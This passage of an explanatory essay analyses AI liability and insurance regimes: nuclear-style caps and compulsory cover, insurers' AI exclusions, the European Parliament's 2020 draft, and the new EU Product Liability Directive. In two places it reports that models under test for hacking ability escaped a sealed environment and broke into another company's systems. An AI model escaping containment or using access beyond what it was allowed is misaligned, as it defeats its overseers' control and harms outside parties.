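Defenders reply that there would otherwise have been no insurance. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, private insurers made clear in the 1950s that they would not cover nuclear power at any price the utilities could afford.

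This explains why the insurance has to be limited, but not why the liability does. Germany and Japan require nuclear operators to buy a fixed amount of cover and leave them liable for everything above it. Unlimited liability means little for a company that would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full. It means much more for a company the size of Google, so a cap would benefit the largest AI developers more than a typical electricity utility.

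### Proposals to copy nuclear liability for AI

The most direct proposal, in Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. As in nuclear law, only the developers would be liable, their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. Legislators could define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as biological or nuclear) or what was harmed (such as a power grid).

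They would need to be precise. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, whose insurers refused to pay after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 because they considered it an act of war. The dispute over about 1.4 billion dollars lasted until 2024.

Trout answers the objection that a cap encourages recklessness by arguing that a company's liability already stops at what it owns, so a cap set well above that, with compulsory insurance, is an improvement. He doubts that a cap much higher than about 200 billion dollars would make developers any more careful, and thinks it would only reduce how much they do. But reducing activity that isn't worth its risks is one of the main purposes of strict liability, so his scheme gives up some of that benefit. He accepts this because he expects frontier AI to bring large benefits to people who don't pay for it.

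He also expects insurance both to guarantee payment and to make developers pay now, through premiums, for the danger they create. This matters because the developers that get ahead may be the ones that most underestimate that danger. Insurers may also supervise their customers. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of cover, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. A second insurer, which the utilities own jointly, requires its members to join an industry safety institute. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

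In a later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that this supervision works better under strict liability than under negligence. Courts rely on industry standards when they judge negligence, so a single insurer covering every developer would have a reason to keep those standards low, because higher ones would make more of its customers negligent. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for accidents whether or not the developer was negligent, so it gains from any research that prevents them.

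That paper also proposes that only the few companies at the frontier be required to insure, for around 2 billion dollars or more each. The policies could not exclude biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure, and developers could not meet the requirement through "captives", insurance companies that they own. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year, compared with about 0.3 percent for an American nuclear site. He expects that nobody would sell cover much beyond 500 million dollars, so he proposes that the government encourage developers to set up a jointly owned insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover together if the developers don't. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund the paper.

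Other proposals borrow single parts of the nuclear system. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called on governments to require AI companies to buy liability insurance on the nuclear model. Benjamin Gil Friedman, writing in Lawfare, would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for, and he hopes this would lead them to watch one another. His proposal resembles the second layer of the nuclear system. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests bonds whose buyers earn interest in normal years and lose their money if a defined AI catastrophe occurs.

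CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered scheme but to wait for better data on losses before setting the amounts. It cites a July 2026 report, whose 37 authors included staff of AIUC, Anthropic and OpenAI, that sketches such a scheme. Private insurance would cover about the first 500 million dollars, an industry pool in the low tens of billions would come next, and the government would come in only above that.

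None of this would get the pedestrian in the drone accident any compensation. An injury costing 400,000 euros is far below any sensible threshold for a catastrophe, so the ordinary rules would still apply.

### What insurers offer now

All American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, which compulsory nuclear insurance covers instead. Insurers are now starting to exclude AI as well, but no law requires anyone to buy replacement cover.

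In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that one of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, and that the regulators have approved over 80 percent of requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover merely because an opponent alleged that AI was involved. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Berkley wrote the exclusion for policies covering directors and professional errors, among others.

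Insurers with permission to exclude AI don't necessarily use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that existing cyber or property policies may still cover some AI losses.

If the delivery company's insurer had adopted the standard exclusion, the policy might not cover the drone accident. The exclusion applies to systems that can create "content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, and lawyers could argue about whether steering a drone counts. Under strict liability, the company would owe the 400,000 euros either way, but it might have to pay without insurance.

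Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to 25 million dollars per organisation and AIUC up to 50 million, which is ample for a drone accident. The largest cover that CSIS mentions for a frontier developer is OpenAI's, reported to be up to 300 million dollars for emerging AI risks. That is well below the 500 million that every American nuclear plant must carry, and below the 1.5 billion that Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost.

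The insurance law specialists Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market for AI insurance to grow, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about routine accidents. But the cyber market took about twenty years to mature, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe.

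### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

CSIS objects that the Price-Anderson Act covers about a hundred reactors, at known sites under one regulator, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. This is a serious problem for any law that channels liability to deployers, but less so for Trout's proposal, because only a few companies build frontier models.

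But with so few companies, a shared layer would be expensive for each one. Raising 15 billion dollars takes 158 million from each of 95 reactors, but would take 2.5 billion from each of six developers. It can also be unclear who the developer is. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. The local company may be too small to pay for the harm, and the American one may not know the chatbot exists.

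Nuclear insurers also had almost no accident data when they began, so the lack of data on AI is less of a difference than it seems. They studied how plants could fail and sent engineers to inspect them. Trout finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they know about but cannot measure exactly, and badly with dangers they never considered, such as the attacks of September 2001. AI probably involves more of the second kind, because developers replace their models so often. Insurers also struggle to see how their customers use AI and to examine the most powerful models, because developers restrict access to those models.

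The record of cyber insurance is discouraging. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two academics who studied it, found that insurers competed on price and did little to improve their customers' security. Trout replies that even crude premiums, based on how widely a company deploys its systems, would discourage excessive activity. That is a fair point, but making it means giving up much of the hope that insurers would act as expert inspectors.

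Misuse by others is a bigger difference between nuclear power and AI. Price-Anderson covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage, which makes sense because the operator guards the site. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has some comparable control, but it has none once it publishes the weights. The nuclear liability regime fits best when a developer loses control of a system on its own premises. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, and the models were clearly OpenAI's.

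Even nuclear law has had trouble with harm across borders. Until the late 1980s the Paris and Vienna systems were separate, so an accident in a country belonging to one did not automatically give victims in the other a claim. China still belongs to neither, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists its operators' liability at only 300 million yuan, a figure last updated in 2011. A reactor's location settles which country's courts hear the claims, but a faulty AI model could injure people in many countries on the same day. Tran doubts that the United States and China, as rivals in AI, would easily agree on who should compensate the victims.

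## The European Parliament's 2020 draft law

A strict liability law for AI has to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, because AI runs both delivery drones and spam filters. Nuclear liability law covers only one kind of installation, so it does not need this distinction. In November 2019 the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies suggested where to draw the line, and the European Parliament built on its ideas in a draft law the following year.

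### What the experts recommended

The experts compared a technology's dangers with those of cars, aircraft and other things that already carried strict liability, on the principle that people exposed to similar dangers should have similar claims. They did not think novelty alone justified strict liability. In 2019 this principle favoured strict liability for machines above a certain weight and speed that move around in public, such as self-driving vehicles, drones and delivery robots, though the group gave no figures for either threshold. It left out smart home appliances, and surgical and industrial robots that stay in one place. Those robots endanger few people, and those people usually have other claims. A patient may have a contract with the hospital, and an injured factory worker has workers' compensation.

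In one of the group's examples, a robot carrying heavy parts malfunctions, drives out of its factory and runs into a passer-by. The passer-by cannot rely on a contract or workers' compensation, so the experts wanted the factory to pay without proof that anyone there was at fault.

The group argued at length about whether owners or producers should be liable. The argument for producers was that once machines replace drivers, faulty technology will cause most accidents, and producers can prevent those most cheaply. But owners still choose the trips, and a producer that had to buy insurance would add the cost to the price they pay. The group settled on its split between frontend and backend operators. For a self-driving car, the frontend operator is the owner, and the backend operator is the company that keeps updating the software and maps. Only the one with more control would be strictly liable.

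A victim can hardly be expected to work out which of the two that is, so the experts wanted legislators to decide this in advance, for instance by making liable whichever provider enters the car in the national register.

They answered the worry that strict liability would discourage research by arguing that unclear liability discourages it more, because a clear rule defines the risk and helps insurers cover it. That is a good argument for a clear rule, but it also supports a clear negligence rule.

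### From Voss's draft to the resolution

The European Parliament cannot introduce EU laws itself, but it can ask the Commission to propose one, and in this case it drafted the law it wanted. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, set out the first version in May 2020 in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*. After amendments, this became a European Parliament resolution of the same title (2020), with a complete draft regulation attached. Members adopted it on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. A regulation applies directly in every EU country, so national parliaments could not have weakened it. In 2022, however, the Commission decided not to propose strict liability.

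The two versions differ in several important ways.

| | Voss's draft, May 2020 | Parliament's text, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is strictly liable | The deployer | Frontend and backend operators |
| Cap for death and injury | €10 million | €2 million |
| Cap for property damage | €2 million | €1 million |
| Immaterial harm | Excluded | Included if significant and if it causes a verifiable economic loss |
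| List of high-risk systems | Five kinds | Blank |

### Who would have been liable

The draft kept the experts' two kinds of operator but added that a backend operator also provides data. *AI and Civil Liability*, a commentary published by the AI-Regulation Chair, a French research group, points out that a designer that buys its data from a broker might not count as a backend operator if a company must provide both the features and the data to qualify.

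The Parliament made all operators jointly and severally liable, rather than picking the one with more control as the experts had suggested. A victim could therefore demand the whole sum from any operator. An operator that had paid in full could then recover part of the money from the others, according to how much control each had over the risk. If one of them could not pay its part, the others would cover it. Joint liability is better for victims because they don't have to investigate the companies' internal arrangements before deciding whom to sue.

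The draft justifies the operator's liability by comparing the operator to a car owner, who also has some control over something that endangers strangers. The operator is also often the first party a victim can identify. Voss had compared the deployer to the owner of a car or a pet, but the Parliament kept only the comparison to a car owner.

The comparison with a car owner works well for a delivery company that sends out drones. It works less well for a company that writes the drones' software and never decides where they fly. But the draft says that the backend operator may have more control over the risk than the frontend operator, which is a reason to include the backend operator anyway.

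### Which systems counted as high-risk

Strict liability would have applied only to systems listed in an annex. Voss listed five: unmanned aircraft, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous devices for cleaning public places. The Parliament left the annex blank, so members voted for strict liability without saying which systems it would cover.

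The Commission would have filled in the list and amended it through delegated acts, which are rules it can adopt by itself unless the Parliament or the national governments object. It would have reviewed the list at least every six months, with help from a committee of national experts, businesses, consumer groups and scientists. The draft's preamble said the Commission should change the sectors on the list only once a year, to give companies time to plan.

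The Commission would have had to choose systems that met the draft's definition of high risk, which is a significant potential for an autonomous system to cause harm in a way that is "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". How significant the potential is depends on how severe and how likely the harm is, how autonomously the system makes decisions, and how and where people use it. The preamble contrasts people in a public square, whom nobody can identify in advance, with a surgical patient who has agreed to the use of the system.

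*AI and Civil Liability* calls this definition vague and subjective. It also fits badly with the systems Voss listed. If a million drone flights reliably produce three injuries, the next injury is random but hardly beyond what people can reasonably expect. Taken literally, the test could exclude a dangerous machine once its accident record was well known. The vagueness would have mattered less in court, where a judge could check whether a system was on the list, than when companies and victims' groups lobbied the Commission about what to put there.

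The list would also have lagged behind new products. Each change would have taken effect six months after the Commission adopted it, so with reviews six months apart, a new kind of robot might have been in use for a year before strict liability applied. The Parliament wanted the Commission to start assessing a system's risk at the same time as its product safety assessment, which would have shortened the delay.

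The resolution also contains an exception to the list. If a system that the Commission had not yet assessed caused repeated incidents with serious harm, its operator would be strictly liable even though the system was not listed. The Commission would then have to promptly consider adding the system, and any listing would apply retroactively from the first proven incident.

*AI and Civil Liability* asks who would decide that incidents were "repeated", and whether two would be enough. It also points out the more basic problem that the exception appears in the resolution but not in the articles of the draft regulation. If the Commission had proposed those articles unchanged and they had become law, courts would have had no such exception to apply.

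### Defences, caps and insurance

The operator of a listed system could not escape liability by showing that it had been careful or arguing that the system had acted autonomously. It would owe nothing if force majeure, an overwhelming outside event, caused the harm. A victim who was partly to blame would get less compensation, and one who was solely to blame would get none. Either side could use the system's data as evidence, although *AI and Civil Liability* notes that most victims would need to pay an expert to interpret it. Contract terms that limited the victim's rights under the regulation would be void.

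For an injury, the operator would pay medical costs, lost earnings and the cost of any new needs. If the victim died, the operator would pay for the funeral and support anyone the victim had a legal duty to maintain. The draft does not mention pain and suffering. The commentary expresses the hope that courts would treat it as part of the physical injury.

The draft is unclear about whether its caps apply to each victim or to all the victims of an accident together. The preamble says that the cap concerns harm to a single person, but article 5 requires courts to reduce everyone's payment if the combined claims from one accident exceed it. If a drone injured five people and each lost 600,000 euros, their claims would total 3 million. Under article 5, they would share the 2 million cap and get 400,000 each, while under the preamble each would get the full 600,000. Voss's draft avoided this ambiguity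 because its 10 million cap was clearly a total for all the victims.

Victims would have had 30 years from the date of the harm to claim for death or injury. For property damage and immaterial harm, the limit would have been 10 years from the damage or loss, or 30 years from the operation of the AI system that caused it, whichever ended first.

Frontend operators of listed systems would have had to carry liability insurance covering these amounts, and backend operators would have needed business or product liability insurance. Existing compulsory policies, such as motor insurance, would have counted if they covered enough. The Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme but encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional disasters in which losses far exceeded the caps. It also admitted that insurers lacked data about AI and might charge too much, and asked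 the Commission to work with them on affordable policies.

Including immaterial harm could have made insurance much harder. If the Commission had listed a credit-scoring system, for example, a shopkeeper denied a loan by that system might have claimed for lost income even if the refusal was justified. Voss had avoided this problem by covering only physical harm and property damage, and leaving discrimination and privacy to existing laws.

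### Presumed fault for everything else

Operators of unlisted systems would have been liable only for fault, with a rebuttable presumption of fault like the one a few EU countries already have. National law would have determined how much victims could recover and how long they had to sue.

An operator could clear itself in either of two ways. It could show that someone had activated the system without its knowledge, despite all reasonable precautions. Or it could show that it had done all of the following:

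- chosen a suitable system for the task;
- put it into operation properly;
- monitored it;
- regularly installed all available updates.

The preamble would have made it fairly easy for a well-organised company to rebut the presumption of fault. Courts were to presume that an operator had chosen a system carefully if the system had a safety certificate, and had maintained it properly if the operator had installed every update. They were also to presume that the operator had run the system carefully if it could show that it had monitored the system regularly and reported irregularities to the manufacturer. For a company with good records, presumed fault would often have led to the same result as ordinary negligence.

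The article could be harsher on ordinary people. It does not limit operators to businesses, so the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner that tripped a visitor would have needed to prove all four steps to use the defence. Read literally, the article would deny the owner that defence over one missed update, even if the update had nothing to do with the accident. Under the preamble, courts should expect less of consumers than of professionals, which would probably have prevented the worst results.

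The draft also included a form of strict liability for hacking. If a third party interfered with an unlisted system and could not be found or could not pay, the operator would have had to pay instead. In the Commission's example of the cleaning robot that hit a stroller, the cleaning company would have been liable if an unknown hacker had taken control of the robot.

Because the draft capped compensation only for listed high-risk systems, a badly injured person could have been better off if the accident involved an unlisted system, which was supposed to be less dangerous. Someone with losses of 3 million euros would get at most 2 million from the operator of a listed system, but might recover everything from the operator of an unlisted one in a country such as France or Belgium. This is a problem for victims of careless operators, but the operator of an unlisted system could avoid paying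 anything by proving that it was careful. *AI and Civil Liability* therefore goes too far when it concludes that operators could face less liability risk with high-risk systems than with others. The experts had wanted people to keep their ordinary fault claims alongside strict liability, but the draft did not include those claims among the ones it expressly preserved.

Gerhard Wagner (2021), a German law professor, objected that the second track would force some member states to give up more generous rules. French law, for instance, can hold people strictly liable for harm caused by things in their keeping. The preamble partly addresses this objection by making an exception for stricter national laws, but the article on presumed fault does not repeat the exception.

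### When the operator is also the producer

A company that keeps updating an AI system may be both its backend operator and its producer. Under the draft, the Product Liability Directive applies to such a company, so the victim would have to prove a defect. If the producer is instead a frontend operator or the system's only operator, the new regulation takes priority and the victim would not have to prove a defect.

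Wagner thought the concept of a backend operator created "needless friction" with the directive. Zech also found that the draft did not settle the responsibility of manufacturers, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*.

In the same resolution, the Parliament made the problem worse by asking the Commission to revise the Product Liability Directive so that "producer" would include developers, programmers and backend operators. The draft regulation covered backend operators only if the directive did not already cover their liability. If the Commission had granted both requests, backend operators would have dropped out of the strict liability regime almost entirely. This would have been close to Voss's original plan, with strict liability for the companies that use AI and product liability for those that develop it.

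If the Commission had put drones on the list, the delivery company would have owed the pedestrian in the drone accident the full 400,000 euros. If the Commission had left them off, the company could have avoided paying by proving that it had chosen a suitable drone, put it into service properly, monitored it and kept it updated. The pedestrian would then have borne the whole loss, as under ordinary negligence.

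## The EU's new Product Liability Directive

When the European Commission decided in 2022 not to propose strict liability for AI, it proposed a revision of the 1985 Product Liability Directive instead. The result, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes AI developers liable for injuries caused by defects in their software, whether or not they were careless. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Victims still have to prove a defect, but courts can order companies to hand over evidence and must sometimes presume the defect.

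### Which countries have adopted it

All 27 member states must have national laws implementing the directive in force by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). Austria finished consulting on a draft in November, but its government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

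At least four countries have passed laws implementing the directive, and several others will probably be late. A directive does not bind private companies until a country turns it into national law, so a victim in a country that is late will generally have to sue under the old rules.

The directive originally applied to products that reached the market after 9 December, while the 1985 law continued to apply to those that reached it before 9 December, so neither covered products that reached it on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the date to 8 December.

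### Software as a product, and its manufacturer

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software. In 2018 the Commission asked experts to help it write guidance on this and other questions, but the experts could not agree and the Commission never finished the guidance. The new directive settles the question by defining software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the preamble lists AI systems as an example.

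The directive does not treat information as a product, so if an e-book wrongly describes a poisonous mushroom as edible, a reader who is poisoned as a result has no claim under it. A chatbot that gives the same advice is software, which the directive does treat as a product, but its answer is information. The directive does not specify which classification takes precedence.

The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French AI news site, notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable for injuries the agent causes, even if another company built it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's official representative in the EU. If neither exists, a company that stores and ships the product can be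 liable. A shop can also be liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

The directive does not hold companies liable if they only use AI. A delivery company that buys a finished drone and flies it, for example, is not liable under the directive, whereas the Parliament's 2020 draft would have made the operator of a dangerous system pay.

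### How a court decides whether software is defective

The directive keeps the 1985 test, the safety that people are entitled to expect, and adds any safety that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, not the particular victim. It considers all the circumstances, including:

- how people will foreseeably use the product, including some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration;
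- the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale;
- the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it;
- safety rules, including those on cybersecurity, and any recalls.

A developer can't avoid liability by listing everything its model might get wrong, because a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. But a model isn't defective just because a better one has been released.

A court applying these factors must still decide how safe an AI system has to be. Suppose a type of drone injures fewer people than human pilots do, but occasionally flies into someone any human would have seen. A court that looks at the overall accident rate would find that the drone is not defective, while a court that thinks people are entitled to expect a drone never to hit a visible pedestrian would find that it is. The second approach would make a developer pay for nearly every such collision,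 which is close to strict liability.

The preamble gives some support to the second approach. It would keep a company liable for harm if the company built a product capable of unexpected behavior. But a preamble only helps courts interpret a law, and the article itself treats a product's ability to learn as just one factor among many.

### Getting evidence from the company

A victim who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. For an AI system, this might include logs and test results. The court can also require the defendant to compile the material and present it in a form the victim can understand. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. Defendants can also ask for relevant evidence from victims.

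A study for the European Commission found that 23 of the 24 countries it examined already had disclosure rules of some kind, but in some, including Germany and Italy, victims had to name the specific document they wanted. This is difficult for someone who doesn't know what documents an AI company has.

The directive does not cover disclosure by companies that are not defendants. A victim who sues only the maker of a robot may therefore be unable to get the AI developer's test results, unless national law allows it. This gives victims a reason to sue both companies.

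### When the court presumes a defect

According to the Commission, 53 percent of rejected product liability claims failed because the victim could not prove the defect or its link to the damage. The directive keeps the burden of proof on the victim but adds several rebuttable presumptions. The court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered;
- the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, for instance because it lacked the logging equipment that the law requires;
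- the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

In complex cases, a court also presumes a defect or causal link if the victim, even after disclosure, faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it but shows that it is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulties. The victim has to argue that the case is too difficult to prove, but doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI system works.

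The directive does not define "likely", and the word's effect could vary by country. Where courts normally require near certainty, it could lower the standard of proof considerably. In Ireland, where the usual standard is already a probability above 50 percent, it would change little if it means "more likely than not". Countries may also differ on "excessive difficulties". Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording, which might conflict with the directive because it generally bars countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules.

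The company can rebut all of these presumptions. It can show that its product was safe enough or that something else caused the injury, and it can dispute that the case was too difficult to prove.

### Updates, learning and undiscoverable defects

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product into circulation. This defence would be useful to AI companies, which frequently change their software. The new directive removes the defence for defects caused by software, by updates or by a lack of updates needed for safety, as long as the product is still within the manufacturer's control. A product counts as within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still supply updates.

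*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which was based on the proposed directive, suggested that a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning might fall outside the manufacturer's control. The final text makes that reading hard to defend, at least for a chatbot that its developer can update.

These rules would help the family in the accident the Commission described, in which a cleaning robot hit a baby stroller, if it had certain causes. The robot's manufacturer could be liable for a faulty update or a missing safety update. It could also be liable if a hacker exploited a weakness that made the robot unsafe, because the hacker's part does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. If the cleaning company had failed to install an available update, or its employee had not been watching the robot, the family would normally have to sue that company for negligence.

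Victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. If an update or the system's own learning changes the product substantially, it counts as a new product and the ten-year period restarts.

The directive keeps the development-risk defence, under which a company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. Because control continues as long as the company can send updates, a developer cannot rely on the state of scientific knowledge at launch if researchers discovered the problem a year later and the model was still running.

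An AI developer might argue that no test could have found one fatal error among billions of possible inputs. The victim could reply that everyone knows such systems behave unexpectedly, and that the developer chose to sell one anyway. Courts will have to decide whether the defect is the particular error or the system's general unreliability. If it is the particular error, the defence could protect developers in the cases where people most want strict liability.

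The defence accounted for only 4 percent of rejected claims under the old directive, though few of those claims can have involved machine learning. When the Commission proposed the new directive, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence for any product, and Spain, France and Hungary excluded it for some. A government can now remove it for other specific categories of product, which could include autonomous drones, if it shows a public interest and gives the Commission six months to comment.

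### Harm and victims left out

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. They cannot recover for damage to the defective product itself or to property that they use only for work. The directive no longer excludes the first 500 euros of property damage. Neither a contract nor a national law may cap the compensation, whereas the Parliament's 2020 draft would have capped it at 2 million euros for death and injury.

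The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, so a user whose AI agent commits him to an expensive sponsorship, as Sebastian Heyneman's did, would have no claim under it. It does not cover privacy violations or discrimination either. The Commission considered including them, for example when biased software rejects a job applicant, but decided that this would overlap with data protection and discrimination law.

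These limits exclude many of the harms people fear from advanced AI. Hugging Face could not sue OpenAI under the directive over the models that broke into its systems, because Hugging Face is a company. A person injured by an escaped model would face a different obstacle if the developer had only been testing it, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor put into service.

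### A general-purpose model in another company's product

Suppose a manufacturer builds a developer's general-purpose model into a home robot, and the robot injures a visitor. The model is a component. If a defect in the model made the robot defective, the visitor can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can then divide the cost under national law. The manufacturer is liable even if it could not inspect the model. It also remains liable if the developer later sends a faulty update, provided the manufacturer agreed to receive updates.

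The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect lay in the robot's design or in the manufacturer's instructions. This will often be the main dispute. A model that writes good emails is not obviously defective just because it is too slow to stop a robot arm. The visitor would have to show that the model itself lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, given its purpose and foreseeable uses. Most victims will probably sue the robot's manufacturer instead. The Commission found only about three court cases a year against component makers under the old directive.

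A company that retrains a model can become its manufacturer if the change is substantial and outside the original developer's control. But a change that the developer authorises counts as within its control, so a developer that sells a retraining service may stay liable as well.

Free and open-source software is exempt only if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A robot company that builds a volunteer's published vision model into its product is liable for the model's defects, though the volunteer is not. A company does not gain the exemption just by charging nothing. If it publishes a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services, a victim could argue that this is a commercial activity. The preamble also describes open-source software as software that anyone may freely use, change and redistribute, which many licences for open-weight models do not allow.

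### How close the directive comes to strict liability

The directive's preamble calls liability without fault "the sole means of adequately addressing" the fair sharing of technological risk, and the Commission's impact assessment calls the regime strict liability. A company can be liable even if it was not careless, but only if its product was defective. If a drone is as safe as people are entitled to expect and still injures someone, the victim bears the loss.

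The Commission considered a stricter option, under which the victim would have had to prove only that the product caused the damage, and the producer would then have had to prove that the product was not defective. This option would also have removed the development-risk defence. The Commission expected it to raise insurance costs by 42 to 83 million euros a year, compared with 14 to 29 million for the option it chose. It rejected the stricter option as unfair to producers and bad for innovation.

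Even 83 million euros is only about 0.25 percent of the estimated 33.4 billion euros that EU businesses paid for product liability insurance in 2021. Cost was therefore a weak reason to reject the alternative, although the cost estimate assumed a few hundred court cases a year and is little guide to a future with many more AI accidents.

No court has applied the new presumptions yet, so scholars can only predict their effect. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that it may be impossible to identify a design defect in an AI system, even under product liability. The presumption for complex cases largely answers this concern, because the victim only has to show that the system was probably defective, without identifying the defect. National courts had already moved in this direction. In 2017 an English appeal court inferred that a motorcycle was defective from the fact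 that its brakes had seized without warning while those on other bikes of the same type had not.

That reasoning is harder to use against AI because every copy of a model is the same, so there may be no sound copy to compare a defective one with. But this can also help victims, because a court may find a product defective if it comes from the same production series as one already proven defective. If this applies to software, one successful claim against a version of a model could make all later claims against that version much easier.

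*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers the directive a significant route to compensation but expects disputes over what counts as a defect in a complex system that adapts. In the United States, according to *Law Proofing the Future*, "strict" product liability has moved towards negligence for faulty designs and warnings, since victims must show that a reasonable alternative was available. European courts could move the same way if they ask what a reasonable developer would have built. A July 2025 study for the European Parliament, as summarised by the law blog Inside Privacy, concluded that the directive does not deal adequately with high-risk AI and called for strict liability without a defect requirement.

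The presumptions will probably bring the directive close to strict liability when an AI system does something plainly wrong, or when a company keeps poor records and cannot explain an accident. They will help claimants much less when a company can show that its system is safe overall. In the earlier billion-dollar accident example, a court might find that the model was as safe as people are entitled to expect once the developer had done the safety work. The developer would then pay nothing for the remaining accidents and would release the model, as it would under negligence.

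Member states can still impose full strict liability through national claims that do not depend on a defect, such as those against the keeper of a drone under German air traffic law. The directive prevents member states from changing its rules but does not affect these claims.

### The drone accident

If the drone and its software reached the market after the directive took effect, the pedestrian can sue the drone's manufacturer and the AI developer. The delivery company is liable only if it also counts as a manufacturer, for instance because it sold the drones under its own brand or substantially modified them by installing the AI system.

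Without a presumption of defectiveness, the pedestrian loses, because nobody can show a defect. The court could realistically presume a defect in three cases: if the developer withholds logs that the court ordered it to disclose, if the court regards flying into a visible person as an obvious malfunction, or if the court accepts both that the software is too complex for the pedestrian to prove a defect and that a defect is likely.

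| What happens in court | Compensation |
|---|---|
| No presumption applies | Nothing |
| The court presumes a defect and the companies cannot disprove it | €400,000 |
| The companies prove that the drone was as safe as people may expect | Nothing |
| The companies prove that nobody could have discovered the defect | Nothing, unless the country has abolished this defence |
| For comparison, full strict liability | €400,000 |

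If the presumption stands, the pedestrian may also recover for pain and suffering where national law allows it. The companies may have to pay even if the drone was not defective, because they could not prove that it was safe. But if their logs show that the drone worked properly and a sudden gust blew it off course, the pedestrian could bear the whole loss.

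## The withdrawn directive and the Parliament's renewed case for strict liability

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new Product Liability Directive. It was meant for victims who sue a company for carelessness rather than for a defective product, and it would have made fault easier to prove without imposing strict liability. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. By then, two legal scholars had criticised it in studies for the European Parliament, and the second scholar wanted to replace it with strict liability.

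The directive would have worked inside each country's negligence law. A court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, once the victim had asked for it directly and got nowhere. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it broke the duty the evidence concerned. A court would also have presumed that a company's fault led to what the AI system did, if the victim showed that:

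- the company broke a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output;
- the output, or the lack of one, caused the damage.

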